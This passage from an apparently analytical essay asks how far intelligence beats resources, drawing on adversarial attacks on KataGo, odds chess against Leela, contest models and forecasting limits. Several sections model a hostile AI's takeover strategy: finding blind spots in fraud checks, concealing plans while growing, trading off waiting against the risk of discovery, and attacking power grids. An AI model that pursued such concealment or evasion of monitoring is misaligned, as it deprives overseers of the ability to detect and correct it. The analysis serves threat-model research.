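Another attacker exploited a weakness unrelated to loops. It got the December 2023 version to give up two stones as if it could then capture one back. The rules forbade the recapture because it would have repeated an earlier position, and a dead group of the attacker's came back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule. The attacker won 91% of games at 512 trials but did worse than the loop attackers when KataGo searched more.

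KataGo has since improved. Wu told Go Magic that it now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved" because loops can combine with other features of a fight in too many ways for anyone to supply examples of them all. In 2025, KataGo's *Extra Networks* still described Go networks in general as weak in fights involving very large groups. KataGo released transformer-based networks in 2026, and *Transformers are here*, published by the game-analysis company AI Sensei, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. That is encouraging, but the networks weren't being tested against an attacker, and the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built had the same flaw.

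### What the attackers had that KataGo lacked

Whether a weak player really beat a strong one is debatable, because the attacker could query KataGo's network before and during every game and could lose as often as it needed to. One participant in the 2023 discussion imagined having a perfect simulator of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, and querying it millions of times to find a way to win. This person thought it would be borderline to say that you had beaten Carlsen yourself. Another replied that they would certainly study Carlsen's games with a computer before a match and play any refutation it found.

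I think the second participant is right that preparation is part of a contest, but counting it changes who the contestants are. The side that beat KataGo included a research team with many graphics chips as well as the weak program it produced. Even so, that side used about a seventh of the computing power that went into KataGo.

Pelrine learned the trick from the attacker's game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, with no computer help and no access to the bot's network. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. For comparison, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 after receiving a two-stone head start.

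People have since used the trick against several leading Go programs besides KataGo, the one the team had studied. The trained attacker did poorly against these, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. An experienced player commenting on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* explained that it had memorized particular sequences that lead KataGo into a loop, while other programs tend to play different moves along the way. But Pelrine understood the idea well enough to adapt it, and he beat Leela Zero by hand.

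But professionals and enthusiasts had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before their program did. The example therefore gives limited reason to hope that people would spot a superhuman opponent's flaws unaided.

KataGo also couldn't adapt. It went into its thousandth game against the attacker exactly as it had gone into the first, whereas a person who kept losing large loops would soon become suspicious of them. This matters because, in the nine rounds of training, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that update a program while its opponents are still learning, which would force an attacker to keep finding new attacks. Such a defense would help much less in a conflict that happens only once, since the target would have no earlier losses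 to learn from.

In a conflict between an AI system and people, much would therefore depend on which side could study the other beforehand. Developers with a copy of the system can test it as often as they like, and they have better access than Wang and colleagues gave their attacker. Their tests would still need to resemble the real conflict, which is easy to arrange in Go and hard for a struggle over a power grid. The system might also study its opponents. A bank's fraud checks, for example, may follow fixed rules for months, and an AI system with a copy of them could look for a blind spot, as the attacker did with KataGo.

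The Go results are strong evidence against the claim that a large enough lead in intelligence makes victory nearly certain in almost any circumstances. KataGo was far stronger than the best humans, yet it lost to an amateur who knew how to exploit a weakness in its play. KataGo still beats nearly everyone who hasn't learned to do this, so the results don't count against the weaker claim that the more skilled side usually wins.

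## How far skill makes up for fewer resources

Pelrine beat a top Go bot even after giving it a nine-stone head start. In chess, the stronger side gives a head start by beginning without a knight, a rook or even the queen. The result of such an odds game shows how large a shortage of material the stronger side's skill can offset. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so each side normally starts with 39 points.

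### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal asked how much material the chess engine Stockfish would have to give up before an ordinary player could beat it. titotal was rated about 1100 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, and Stockfish 14 about 3549. The Elo formula gives titotal roughly a 1 in 1.3 million chance in a normal game.

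The chess engine Stockfish lost nine games out of ten when it played without its queen, and won about half without its two bishops. Without a rook, nominally a smaller handicap than two bishops, it won some 20 games in a row before titotal drew one, and titotal needed about 30 more games to win. When Stockfish played without a knight, it beat titotal every time.

titotal's method with the extra queen was to avoid obvious mistakes and exchange pieces at every opportunity. The game starts at 39 points to 30, a lead of 30%. Once all the knights and bishops have gone, it stands at 27 to 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left for setting traps. An extra rook is harder to use because it starts in a corner and usually joins the fight late. By the time titotal's rook came into play, Stockfish had normally won back most of the difference.

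titotal was replying to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared people fighting a superintelligence to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that the details of such a fight hardly matter because the amateur can't expect to win. The same reasoning would have predicted that Stockfish could beat titotal without its queen. titotal concluded that some shortages of resources are too large for any amount of intelligence to overcome. One consequence is that a less intelligent AI that cooperates with people might defeat a more intelligent one that doesn't.

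The general conclusion is right for chess, since no player, however skilled, can checkmate with a lone king. But the experiment underestimated how much missing material skill can make up for, because Stockfish plays odds games much worse than a program of its strength could.

### Why it helps to expect mistakes

Stockfish looks for the move that does best against the best reply. This works well from a level start but badly from a lost position, where every move loses to perfect play. The American grandmaster Larry Kaufman gives an example in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024). One losing move gives up a rook, which is practically the same as resigning. Another allows a checkmate that begins with a sacrifice, which even a grandmaster might overlook. Against a human opponent, the second move clearly offers the better chance.

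*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain how Stockfish differs from an engine built for odds games. Random play can't be exploited, but it does no better than usual against someone who always plays rock. Always playing paper would win every game against that opponent, but it would lose to anyone who saw it coming. Stockfish plays something like the random strategy, and the odds engine plays something like paper.

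Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that learned chess by the same method as AlphaZero. Kaufman and other volunteers run versions of it, called the Leela odds bots, that anyone can play on the website Lichess. The bots first used a setting called contempt, which makes Leela treat its opponent as weaker than itself. Even this was a big improvement. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* puts an early version without its queen at about 1800 on Lichess in games of moderate length. titotal's rating for such games was about 1600, so the Elo formula predicts that titotal would have scored 24% against this version instead of 90%.

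The next step was to train networks specifically for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes training games in which Leela played without a knight, and with its contempt setting on, against an engine that imitates strong human players.

The third improvement changed how Leela searches. Like AlphaGo Zero, Leela normally spends more of its trials on the replies that look best for the opponent. When Leela is a queen down, searching deeper therefore finds more ways for the opponent to win, and Leela rejects traps that a person would probably fall into. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) proposed that the program stop revising how often it expects each reply after a set number of trials has passed through a position where the opponent is to move. It still searches its own moves as deeply as before.

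Suppose Leela can set a trap that is worth 0.6 to it if the opponent makes a natural reply and −1 if the opponent finds the one correct reply. In the first ten trials, the search tries natural replies nine times and the correct one once. An ordinary search soon concentrates on the correct reply, values the trap at nearly −1, and chooses a dull move worth −0.7 instead. Joshi's version keeps the correct reply at one trial in ten, so it values the trap at 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.44 and plays it.

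Joshi compared the two kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, examining 20,000 positions instead of 800 made Leela play worse, because the search assumed a far better opponent than the one it faced. The extra computing power helped a great deal when Leela used search-contempt instead. Joshi reports that switching to search-contempt also gained the bots about 150 rating points against people online.

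Expecting mistakes is only part of the explanation. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman (2025) argues that the side with less material should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. titotal's method applies the same reasoning to the side with more material. Ordinary engines don't avoid exchanges enough, and Kaufman says the odds bots clearly outperform these engines even against traditional chess programs.

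### Leela against masters and grandmasters

Before these improvements, strong players could usually beat a program that started without a knight. The engine Komodo Dragon won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three such matches against grandmasters. Leela with contempt did no better in March 2024, when it lost a fast match to the grandmaster David Navara. Later that year, Leela with a specially trained network lost only two of 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move for each player. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) notes that Awonder Liang, who lost to this version of Leela that December, had almost the same rating as Navara, so the change in result came mostly from the network.

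| Date | Opponent | Leela starts without | Time limit | Leela's wins | Draws | Leela's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | A knight | Fast | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | A knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds per move | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | A knight | Fast | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| February–December 2025 | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | A rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | 39 | 11 | 9 |
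| November 2025 | Club players and masters in Jerusalem | A rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds per move | 18 | 8 | 5 |

By early 2025, knight odds were no longer enough for any human to match Leela at blitz (games in which each player has only a few minutes). In *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), Kaufman reports that Leela scored 8.5 points out of 9 against Fabiano Caruana, one of the world's best players. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players, lost a blitz match at knight odds by 14 to 2. He expected a rook to make much more difference than a knight, but he also lost a match at rook odds, by 9.5 to 4.5.

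The Jerusalem event is the best test at slower time limits. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that the players met at a club, which made cheating difficult, and could win money, which gave them a reason to try hard. Those who played at rook odds, with Leela starting a rook down, had an average rating of 2166, well above that of most club players. They had an hour and a half each, while Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer that ran up to 12 games at once. Leela still scored 71%, equivalent to a rating of 2321 despite the missing rook. Many of the players were young and improving, so their ratings probably understated their strength.

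No one in Jerusalem won with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90–92%. Lichess calculates accuracy by checking each move against Stockfish. The measure partly depends on the result, since a player who starts a rook ahead and loses must have made mistakes, but the mistakes were often small. Leela kept the position complicated and won back material a little at a time until one serious error by the player made the game close, and it usually won from there.

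A player who only wants a draw has an easier task. In the discussion under Kaufman's post, an amateur with a Lichess rating of 2082 posted three blitz draws against the rook-odds bot. In two of them, the player blocked the position with pawns and then moved the king back and forth between two squares for dozens of moves, without trying to use the extra rook. In a conflict over resources, the side that already has them may also need only a draw. For example, a city that holds the water rights to a river only has to keep them from a company that wants them.

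### What a piece is worth

Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* estimates that each additional point of missing material lowers Leela's rating by about 70 Elo points. A queen is worth six points more than a knight, so giving up a queen instead of a knight lowers the rating by about 420 points more. The first missing piece has a much larger effect. The project estimated that at classical time limits, which give each player an hour or more, a grandmaster rated about 2600 would be an even match for Leela playing without a knight. The best programs are rated about 1,000 points higher than that in normal chess.

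How much a lead in resources helps also depends on how well its holder can use it. In chess, titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the rank below grandmaster), about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. This is why titotal's father could win without a queen against titotal as a child, but Stockfish couldn't against titotal as an adult.

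The pattern was reversed when programs played each other. Hintze, in *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level* (2022), matched Stockfish against itself at 20 depths of search, with 21 different sets of missing pieces. Versions that searched less deeply lost more rating points for a missing piece than those that searched more deeply. Hintze suggests that draws may be part of the reason, since the stronger versions drew more often and against a wider range of opponents. Another likely reason is that even a shallow search finds captures of undefended pieces, which a child often misses. Hintze warns that no engine plays like a human, so Kaufman's experience is probably the better guide to how people use an advantage.

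### Thinking time

Time to think is also a resource in odds chess. Leela's rook-odds results correspond to a rating of 2909 in three-minute blitz against top grandmasters, but only 2321 in Jerusalem, where its opponent had an hour and a half. Leela played at about the same speed in both cases, so the gap of nearly 600 points mostly reflects how much better people play with more time. At 70 rating points for each point of material, the extra time is worth almost as much as a queen.

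Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a March 2026 test of an even larger handicap, in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. The organizers offered $300 to the first titled player to win a series of 30 blitz games. With three minutes per player, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong opponents, so the organizers offered an extra second per move. Games that Leela lost averaged more than 70 moves, so in those games the extra time gave its opponent over a minute on top of the original three. Leela's performance fell by more than 100 rating points, although its opponents' practice may explain some of the drop, since most people played the slower games after the faster ones.

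Even then, the only person to win was Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, who scored 20 points to Leela's 14. The next best result was a 25 to 32 loss. The organizers then announced a challenge in which Leela would start without both knights, which they estimated to be a slightly larger handicap.

In the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), the chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that blitz proves nothing because people make blind errors at that speed. Kaufman conceded that the bot's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games, but compared a strong grandmaster playing blitz with an ordinary 2200 player who has half an hour. On this view, blitz still measures how much of a lead a moderately strong player needs.

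Outside chess, the two sides often disagree about how fast the contest should go. If an AI system offers a government a contract, officials can take months to study it and ask other experts. If the AI attacks a power grid, the operators may have seconds. One of titotal's readers argued that an AI's speed would make people seem like plants to it. Speed would help the AI most in contests where nobody has to wait for the other side to move, and least where people can impose a delay.

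### The contest success function

Economists describe contests of this kind with a formula called a contest success function. It combines resources and skill into a chance of winning. In a common version, associated with the economist Gordon Tullock,

Chance of winning = (*aR*)^*m* / ((*aR*)^*m* + *S*^*m*)

- *R* is what the more skilled side commits to the contest, such as money, soldiers or computing power.
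- *S* is what the other side commits.
- *a* is the effectiveness advantage. If *a* is 3, the more skilled side gets three times as much out of each unit.
- *m* measures how decisive superiority is. When *m* is 0, every contest is a coin flip. When *m* is very large, the side with even a slight lead almost always wins.

Suppose a company spends $1 million on a lawsuit against a city that spends $9 million, and the company's lawyers get three times as much out of each dollar. Then *aR* is 3 and *S* is 9. If *m* is 1, the company's chance of winning is 3/(3 + 9), or 25%. If *m* is 2, it is 9/(9 + 81), or 10%. Better lawyers would change the figures as follows.

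| Effectiveness advantage | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 | *m* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 10% | 1% |
| 9 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 27 | 75% | 90% | 99% |

The company breaks even when its advantage in effectiveness equals the city's advantage in resources, whatever the value of *m*. A more decisive contest therefore favors whichever side has the larger product of skill and resources, rather than favoring skill in particular.

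The Elo formula works the same way if each side's lottery tickets are its skill times its resources, raised to the power *m*. In Jones's experiments with Hex, a program with twice its opponent's computing power won about two games in three, which corresponds to an *m* of 1. Chess pieces are far more decisive. Going from knight odds to queen odds cuts Leela's material by one-sixth, from 36 points to 30. That loss is worth 420 rating points, which divides Leela's lottery tickets by 11 and would require an *m* of about 13. So we can't assume that the *m* from one game applies to a lawsuit or a war.

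The effectiveness advantage varies just as much. An AI system might be thousands of times better than people at finding flaws in software, yet hardly better at stopping a missile headed for its server farm at 800 km/h, to use titotal's example. The formula also assumes that skill multiplies resources, so a side with no resources has no chance. If a side can use skill to get its first resources, for instance by persuading someone to hand them over, the formula applies only after it has done so.

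### Lanchester's square law

In some fights, numbers count for more than the contest success function suggests. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a model in 1916 in which two armies shoot at each other and every soldier can aim at every enemy. Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of soldiers, and *p* and *q* the rates at which one soldier on each side puts enemies out of action. Then

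Rate at which *A* falls = *q* × *B*

Rate at which *B* falls = *p* × *A*

It follows that *pA*² − *qB*² stays the same throughout the battle. If it starts above zero, the first army still has soldiers left when the second has none. An army's strength is therefore its quality times the square of its numbers. If the enemy has three times as many soldiers as you, each of yours has to be nine times as effective for the armies to be equally strong.

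A larger army has two advantages, because it fires more shots and each of its soldiers receives a smaller share of the enemy's fire. If 300 soldiers fight 100 of equal quality until the smaller army is destroyed, about 283 of the 300 survive, since 300² − 100² is roughly 283².

Skill can change whether this law applies. If the smaller army holds a narrow bridge where soldiers can only fight one on one, strength is quality times numbers, and soldiers who are three times as effective can hold off three times as many. The skilled side can also try to fight its enemy in parts. An army of 500 would lose to 700 soldiers of equal quality, but if it could fight 300 of them first and the other 400 later, the two sides would be evenly matched, because 300² + 400² = 500².

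The model leaves out retreat, surrender, supply and morale, and few conflicts over resources are gun battles. But the idea that concentration matters applies more widely. A thousand companies that each defend their own network against the same attacker are much weaker than their combined security budget suggests, unless they share what they learn.

### The paradox of power

These formulas take the resources committed to the contest as given, but each side decides how much to commit. The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1991 that this decision often helps the poorer side, and called the result the paradox of power. A poor country loses less than a rich neighbor does by diverting money from production, and has more to gain from the fight, so it commits a larger share of its resources.

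In a simple version of Hirshleifer's model, two countries divide their resources between producing and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, which they split in proportion to their fighting efforts, so *m* is 1. Suppose one country has 60 units of resources and the other has 40. If each chooses the best response to the other, both put 25 units into fighting. That leaves a pool of 50, and the poorer country gets 25, the same as the richer one.

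The effect is weaker when the gap is larger, but it doesn't disappear. If the countries have 90 and 10 units, the poorer one puts all 10 into fighting and the richer one about 22. The poorer country then gets 32% of the pool with 10% of the resources. If the contest is more decisive, with an *m* of 2, its share falls to 17%.

The same choice can reduce the value of skill. Suppose the country with 40 units gets nine times as much from each unit of fighting effort as the country with 60. If both made the same effort, the more skilled country would get 90% of the pool. But the less skilled country's best response is to make three times as much effort, 37.5 units to 12.5, which cuts the skilled country's share to 75%.

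Hirshleifer's argument could favor either side in a conflict between people and an AI system. People own nearly everything, but they also have hospitals to run and children to raise, so they might commit only a small part of what they own. A system with only one goal could commit everything it had. But if people recognized a serious threat in time, they could greatly increase their effort, as governments do in wartime.

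### Growing before fighting

An agent that is too weak to win today can wait and gather resources. Leela does something like this within a single game when it starts a rook behind, avoiding exchanges and recovering material piece by piece until it can win. A reader objected to titotal that a malevolent AI would behave the same way and "isn't going to politely announce itself at its weakest position". On this view, people would discover the conflict only once the AI was sure to win, so the early fight, in which they have the equivalent of a queen's advantage, would never take place.

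titotal's scenario does depend on catching the AI early, while it still relies on people for electricity and servers. But waiting has a cost as well, because the other side may notice. Take the contest in which the skilled side starts with a 25% chance, with an effectiveness advantage of 3, 1 unit of resources against 9, and an *m* of 1. Suppose that its resources double every year, that the other side's stay the same, and that it loses if anyone discovers its plans before it acts.

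| Years of waiting | Chance of winning if still unnoticed | Overall chance with a 20% risk of discovery each year | Overall chance with a 50% risk of discovery each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 40% | 32% | 20% |
| 2 | 57% | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 73% | 37% | 9% |
| 4 | 84% | 34% | 5% |

When the risk of discovery is 20% a year, the skilled side does best to wait two or three years. When the risk is 50%, waiting makes its position worse. The first year of waiting raises its chance of winning from 25% to 40% if it goes undiscovered, so waiting that year helps only if the risk of discovery is below 37.5%. Good monitoring could therefore lead a hostile system to act early, when it is weakest, or to seek a settlement instead of fighting.

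The skilled side has some influence over these numbers. titotal's reader called detecting deceit "a battle of brains", and a more intelligent system would presumably be better at hiding. It might also grow faster than people expect. The reader also claimed that no superintelligence would let itself be caught before victory was certain. That assumes hiding is always possible, but some resources are hard to hide. A new data center needs power lines, cooling and construction workers, so it is harder to hide than money or stolen computing time, which can move through many accounts.

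The same reader pointed out that people reliably beat computer opponents in strategy games, even at the higher difficulty levels, where the computer often gets large extra resources. This is a fair example of skill overcoming a shortage of resources. But the players, like KataGo's attackers, can lose as often as they like, whereas an AI system that tried and failed to take control of real resources might not get another attempt. It also might not be able to wait for a better moment if its developers planned to replace it within the year.

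## How unpredictability limits the value of better planning

An AI system that hides for years before acting against people needs a plan that will still work when it acts. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) accept that AI will surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science, but doubt that greater intelligence would help much with plans that long. Many real systems become unpredictable beyond a certain point, after which a brilliant forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. For example, a computer simulation of the atmosphere predicts tomorrow's temperature much better than the historical average does, but loses that advantage for forecasts more than about ten days ahead.

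Barak and Edelman expect decisions to follow the same pattern. Engineers can test a bridge's design before anyone builds it, so an AI that produces better designs will soon prove useful. But nobody can be sure that a company's ten-year strategy is good until the company has followed it, and by then the market will have changed in ways nobody foresaw. They therefore think an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive, and they note that today's chief executives don't generally have the highest scores on cognitive tests.

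They are especially doubtful about plans too elaborate for people to follow. A chess program may sacrifice its queen because it has found a good answer to every possible reply, and the only explanation of the move may be an enormous tree of variations. A company that let an AI make a comparable sacrifice in business would have to trust it for years without measurable gains. Meanwhile, chance events would keep putting the company in situations the plan didn't cover.

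One of their readers objected that scientists and engineers also plan for the long term. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional spaces, but it wasn't obvious that the outline would work until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Many companies, by contrast, plan only for the next quarter. That is a good reason not to sort jobs by how far ahead people plan in them. It probably matters more whether people can check the work along the way, as mathematicians can check each step of a long proof.

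### How far ahead anyone can predict

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every particle. Nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Chaos theory explains why knowing all this approximately isn't nearly as good. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the present grows exponentially, so a forecast is usable only until the error becomes too large:

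Forecast horizon = (1/*k*) × ln(*D*/*e*)

- *e* is the error in the first measurement.
- *D* is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate.
- *k* is the rate at which errors grow. An error doubles every 0.69/*k* units of time.

After a time *t*, the error is *e* multiplied by exp(*kt*). Setting this equal to *D* and solving for *t* gives the formula. Suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every two days and the forecaster can tolerate an error of 3.2 degrees. If the first measurement is off by 0.1 degrees, the error reaches 3.2 degrees after five doublings, or ten days.

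| Error in the first measurement | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.1 degrees | 10 days |
| 0.0001 degrees | 30 days |
| 0.0000001 degrees | 50 days |

Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten doublings, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly 1,000. In this example, that extends the forecast by 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days. Forecasting a year ahead would require a first measurement with an error below 10⁻⁵⁴ degrees.

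More intelligence could reduce *e* by designing better instruments and models, but the system determines *k*. There is also a limit to how small *e* can get, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents even a superintelligence with unlimited computing power from knowing both the exact position and the exact momentum of a particle. A chaotic system can magnify this atomic-scale uncertainty until it affects things we can see.

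Chaotic systems can still have predictable averages. No one can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but the month will almost certainly be warmer than January. Insurers rely on averages of this kind, and a superintelligence might find useful patterns that people have missed. In some chaotic systems, though, the averages also shift unpredictably.

The human brain may be partly chaotic. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically in some conditions but not others. If this makes some human behavior unpredictable, even a superintelligence would struggle to control someone precisely for a long time. It could still manipulate people, since con artists do so without predicting anyone's exact thoughts.

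Wars, elections and economies are harder to fit to the formula, because nobody has measured a constant *k* for them. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* nevertheless argues that such systems, like living things, are too complex for anyone to predict or control fully. It points out a tension in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which holds that no one, however clever, could have predicted the peacock's tail, but also guesses that a superintelligence would need less than a week to learn to design new life forms from DNA. Both claims could be true, because a designer, unlike a forecaster, can choose systems that behave predictably. But identifying those systems may take many slow experiments.

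### What a player can do without a long forecast

In a contest, an agent only has to predict better than its rival, not perfectly. Suppose two companies trade electricity, and demand depends on the temperature. One can forecast the temperature 10 days ahead and the other 30. Both know what demand will be next week and neither knows what it will be in two months, but if a heat wave is 20 days away, only the second company can forecast it and buy electricity from the first before the price rises. The second company's lead in forecasting range, in days, is (1/*k*) times the logarithm of the ratio between the two companies' errors.

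A lead of 20 days could make an electricity trader a lot of money, but it would barely help someone choosing where to build a power station that will run for 40 years. Barak and Edelman's argument therefore implies that greater intelligence helps only within a limited range, though it may help a great deal there.

Frequent correction can also replace foresight. A driver crossing a city watches the road and changes route instead of predicting every traffic jam. In the temperature example, an agent that can take a new measurement every two days and act on it never needs a forecast more than two days ahead. A good pinball player can keep the ball within reach of the flippers without being able to predict where it will be after ten bounces. An AI chief executive might outperform a human one without a ten-year plan, by making slightly better decisions every week.

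Chaos can make a system easier to steer, because small pushes have large effects and an agent that predicts well enough can choose pushes with the effects it wants. But the agent has to keep pushing, and a rival who also makes frequent corrections can undo their effects. For example, a power grid operator might reverse each disturbance despite being far less intelligent than whoever caused it.

Mistakes are hardest to correct for an agent that has to act in secret. A company can try a new price in one town and change it if sales fall, but a system plotting to seize resources can't test its plan so freely, because any trial might reveal the plan. It therefore depends more on foresight than a company does, and Barak and Edelman's argument applies to it more strongly.

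Another reply is that small advantages compound. Suppose a trader makes even-money bets with a 51% chance of winning and stakes 2% of their money each time. The trader will typically be only about 2% richer after 100 bets, but will typically have more than seven times the original sum after 10,000. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a startup founder who said the company's AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That is almost 16 doublings, or one about every two weeks.

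Alexander believes the founder, but founders whose AI lost money are probably less likely to report it. The example still shows that compounding requires many bets that pay out quickly and a market big enough to absorb them. Governments make decisions about war too rarely for a small edge to compound this way.

Finally, an AI might need only one kind of long-range plan that people can't match. Another of Barak and Edelman's readers pointed out that they would have to rule out every such plan, which rules of thumb like theirs can't do. That is logically right, but the AI's advantage would also have to be in a skill that leads to control over other things. Superhuman hacking might give an AI control over an electricity supply, which superhuman chess hasn't done, and Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI to become superhuman at hacking.

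### AI against human forecasters

Forecasting tournaments are a direct test of how much better thinking improves predictions. The forecasting site Metaculus has matched a team of AI systems, or bots, against ten professional forecasters chosen for their records. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that actually occurred. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages since 2024.

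| Tournament | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that if the professionals gave the actual outcome a 60% chance, the bots gave it about 49%. A score of −0.26 means that the bots gave it 59.8%, a gap so small that it could easily be luck. Individual professionals took the top four places in the summer, although they held only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. The ten best bots scored −0.26 as a team, but a team of all 274 did worse, scoring −12.08.

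ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems' results were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. One system, built by the company Cassi AI, ranked slightly above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites. Good Judgment, a forecasting company that works with superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, so AI systems that keep improving are compared with a fixed human result. The institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall.

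The market itself may be harder to beat. Dominus (2026) analyzed the ForecastBench results for questions where the forecaster saw the current market price. Of the forecasters with enough results to test, 442 did worse than they would have by copying the price, and none reliably beat it. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

The results so far are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that trained forecasters are already close to the limit, but also with AI passing the human level on its way to a much higher one. As *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) observes, there is a limit to how predictable social systems are, but we don't yet know where it is.

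At some tasks, ordinary human judgment is well below the best achievable. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked language models and people to predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money, while fundraising was still under way. The models compared every project with every other in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. The best model ordered about 79% of the pairs correctly, compared with roughly 60% for the best human forecaster and 50% for guessing. The human participants were 346 managers and three trained investors, not superforecasters.

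All these tests cover short periods. Kickstarter campaigns end within weeks, and typical Metaculus questions were about how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter or whether OpenAI would file to sell shares before mid-March. There is less evidence about forecasts over several years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Expertise apparently gave the specialists no overall advantage, which fits Barak and Edelman's view. But the comparison is between two groups of able people, so it can't show how a much more intelligent forecaster would have done.

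### How long a task AI can finish

Barak and Edelman also gave a reason to expect that training AI for long-term strategy would be difficult. Reinforcement learning works only if the system sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, the system will finish a 100-step task 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about four times in 100,000. A company that has alienated its customers can't go back and try something else, as a chess program can by returning to an earlier position.

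AI systems have nevertheless begun to complete very long tasks. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude spent 11 days, largely without human help, writing the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Mathematicians had known since the 1990s that the theorem was true. Claude wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

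The task was long, but Claude could always check a step quickly with the proof-checking program, so a dead end wasted little effort. Claude's success is strong evidence that AI can keep working toward a distant result, but much weaker evidence that it could run a company for ten years, where a bad decision may look good until it is too late to reverse.

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models complete by how long they would take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. That raises the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Models released since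 then have exceeded the February estimate.

The institute calls such measurements inexact because models fail at some tasks that people do quickly, yet easily complete others that people find hard. The measurements also cover only cybersecurity, where an agent can usually tell whether something has worked.

Business simulations come closer to what a chief executive does. Csaszar and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Allen and McDonald tested AI on strategic decisions in one, but caution that a simulation has fixed rules linking decisions to profits, so doing well in it doesn't demonstrate foresight about a real market. This applies to any simulation, however many years of business it covers.

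### People equipped with AI tools

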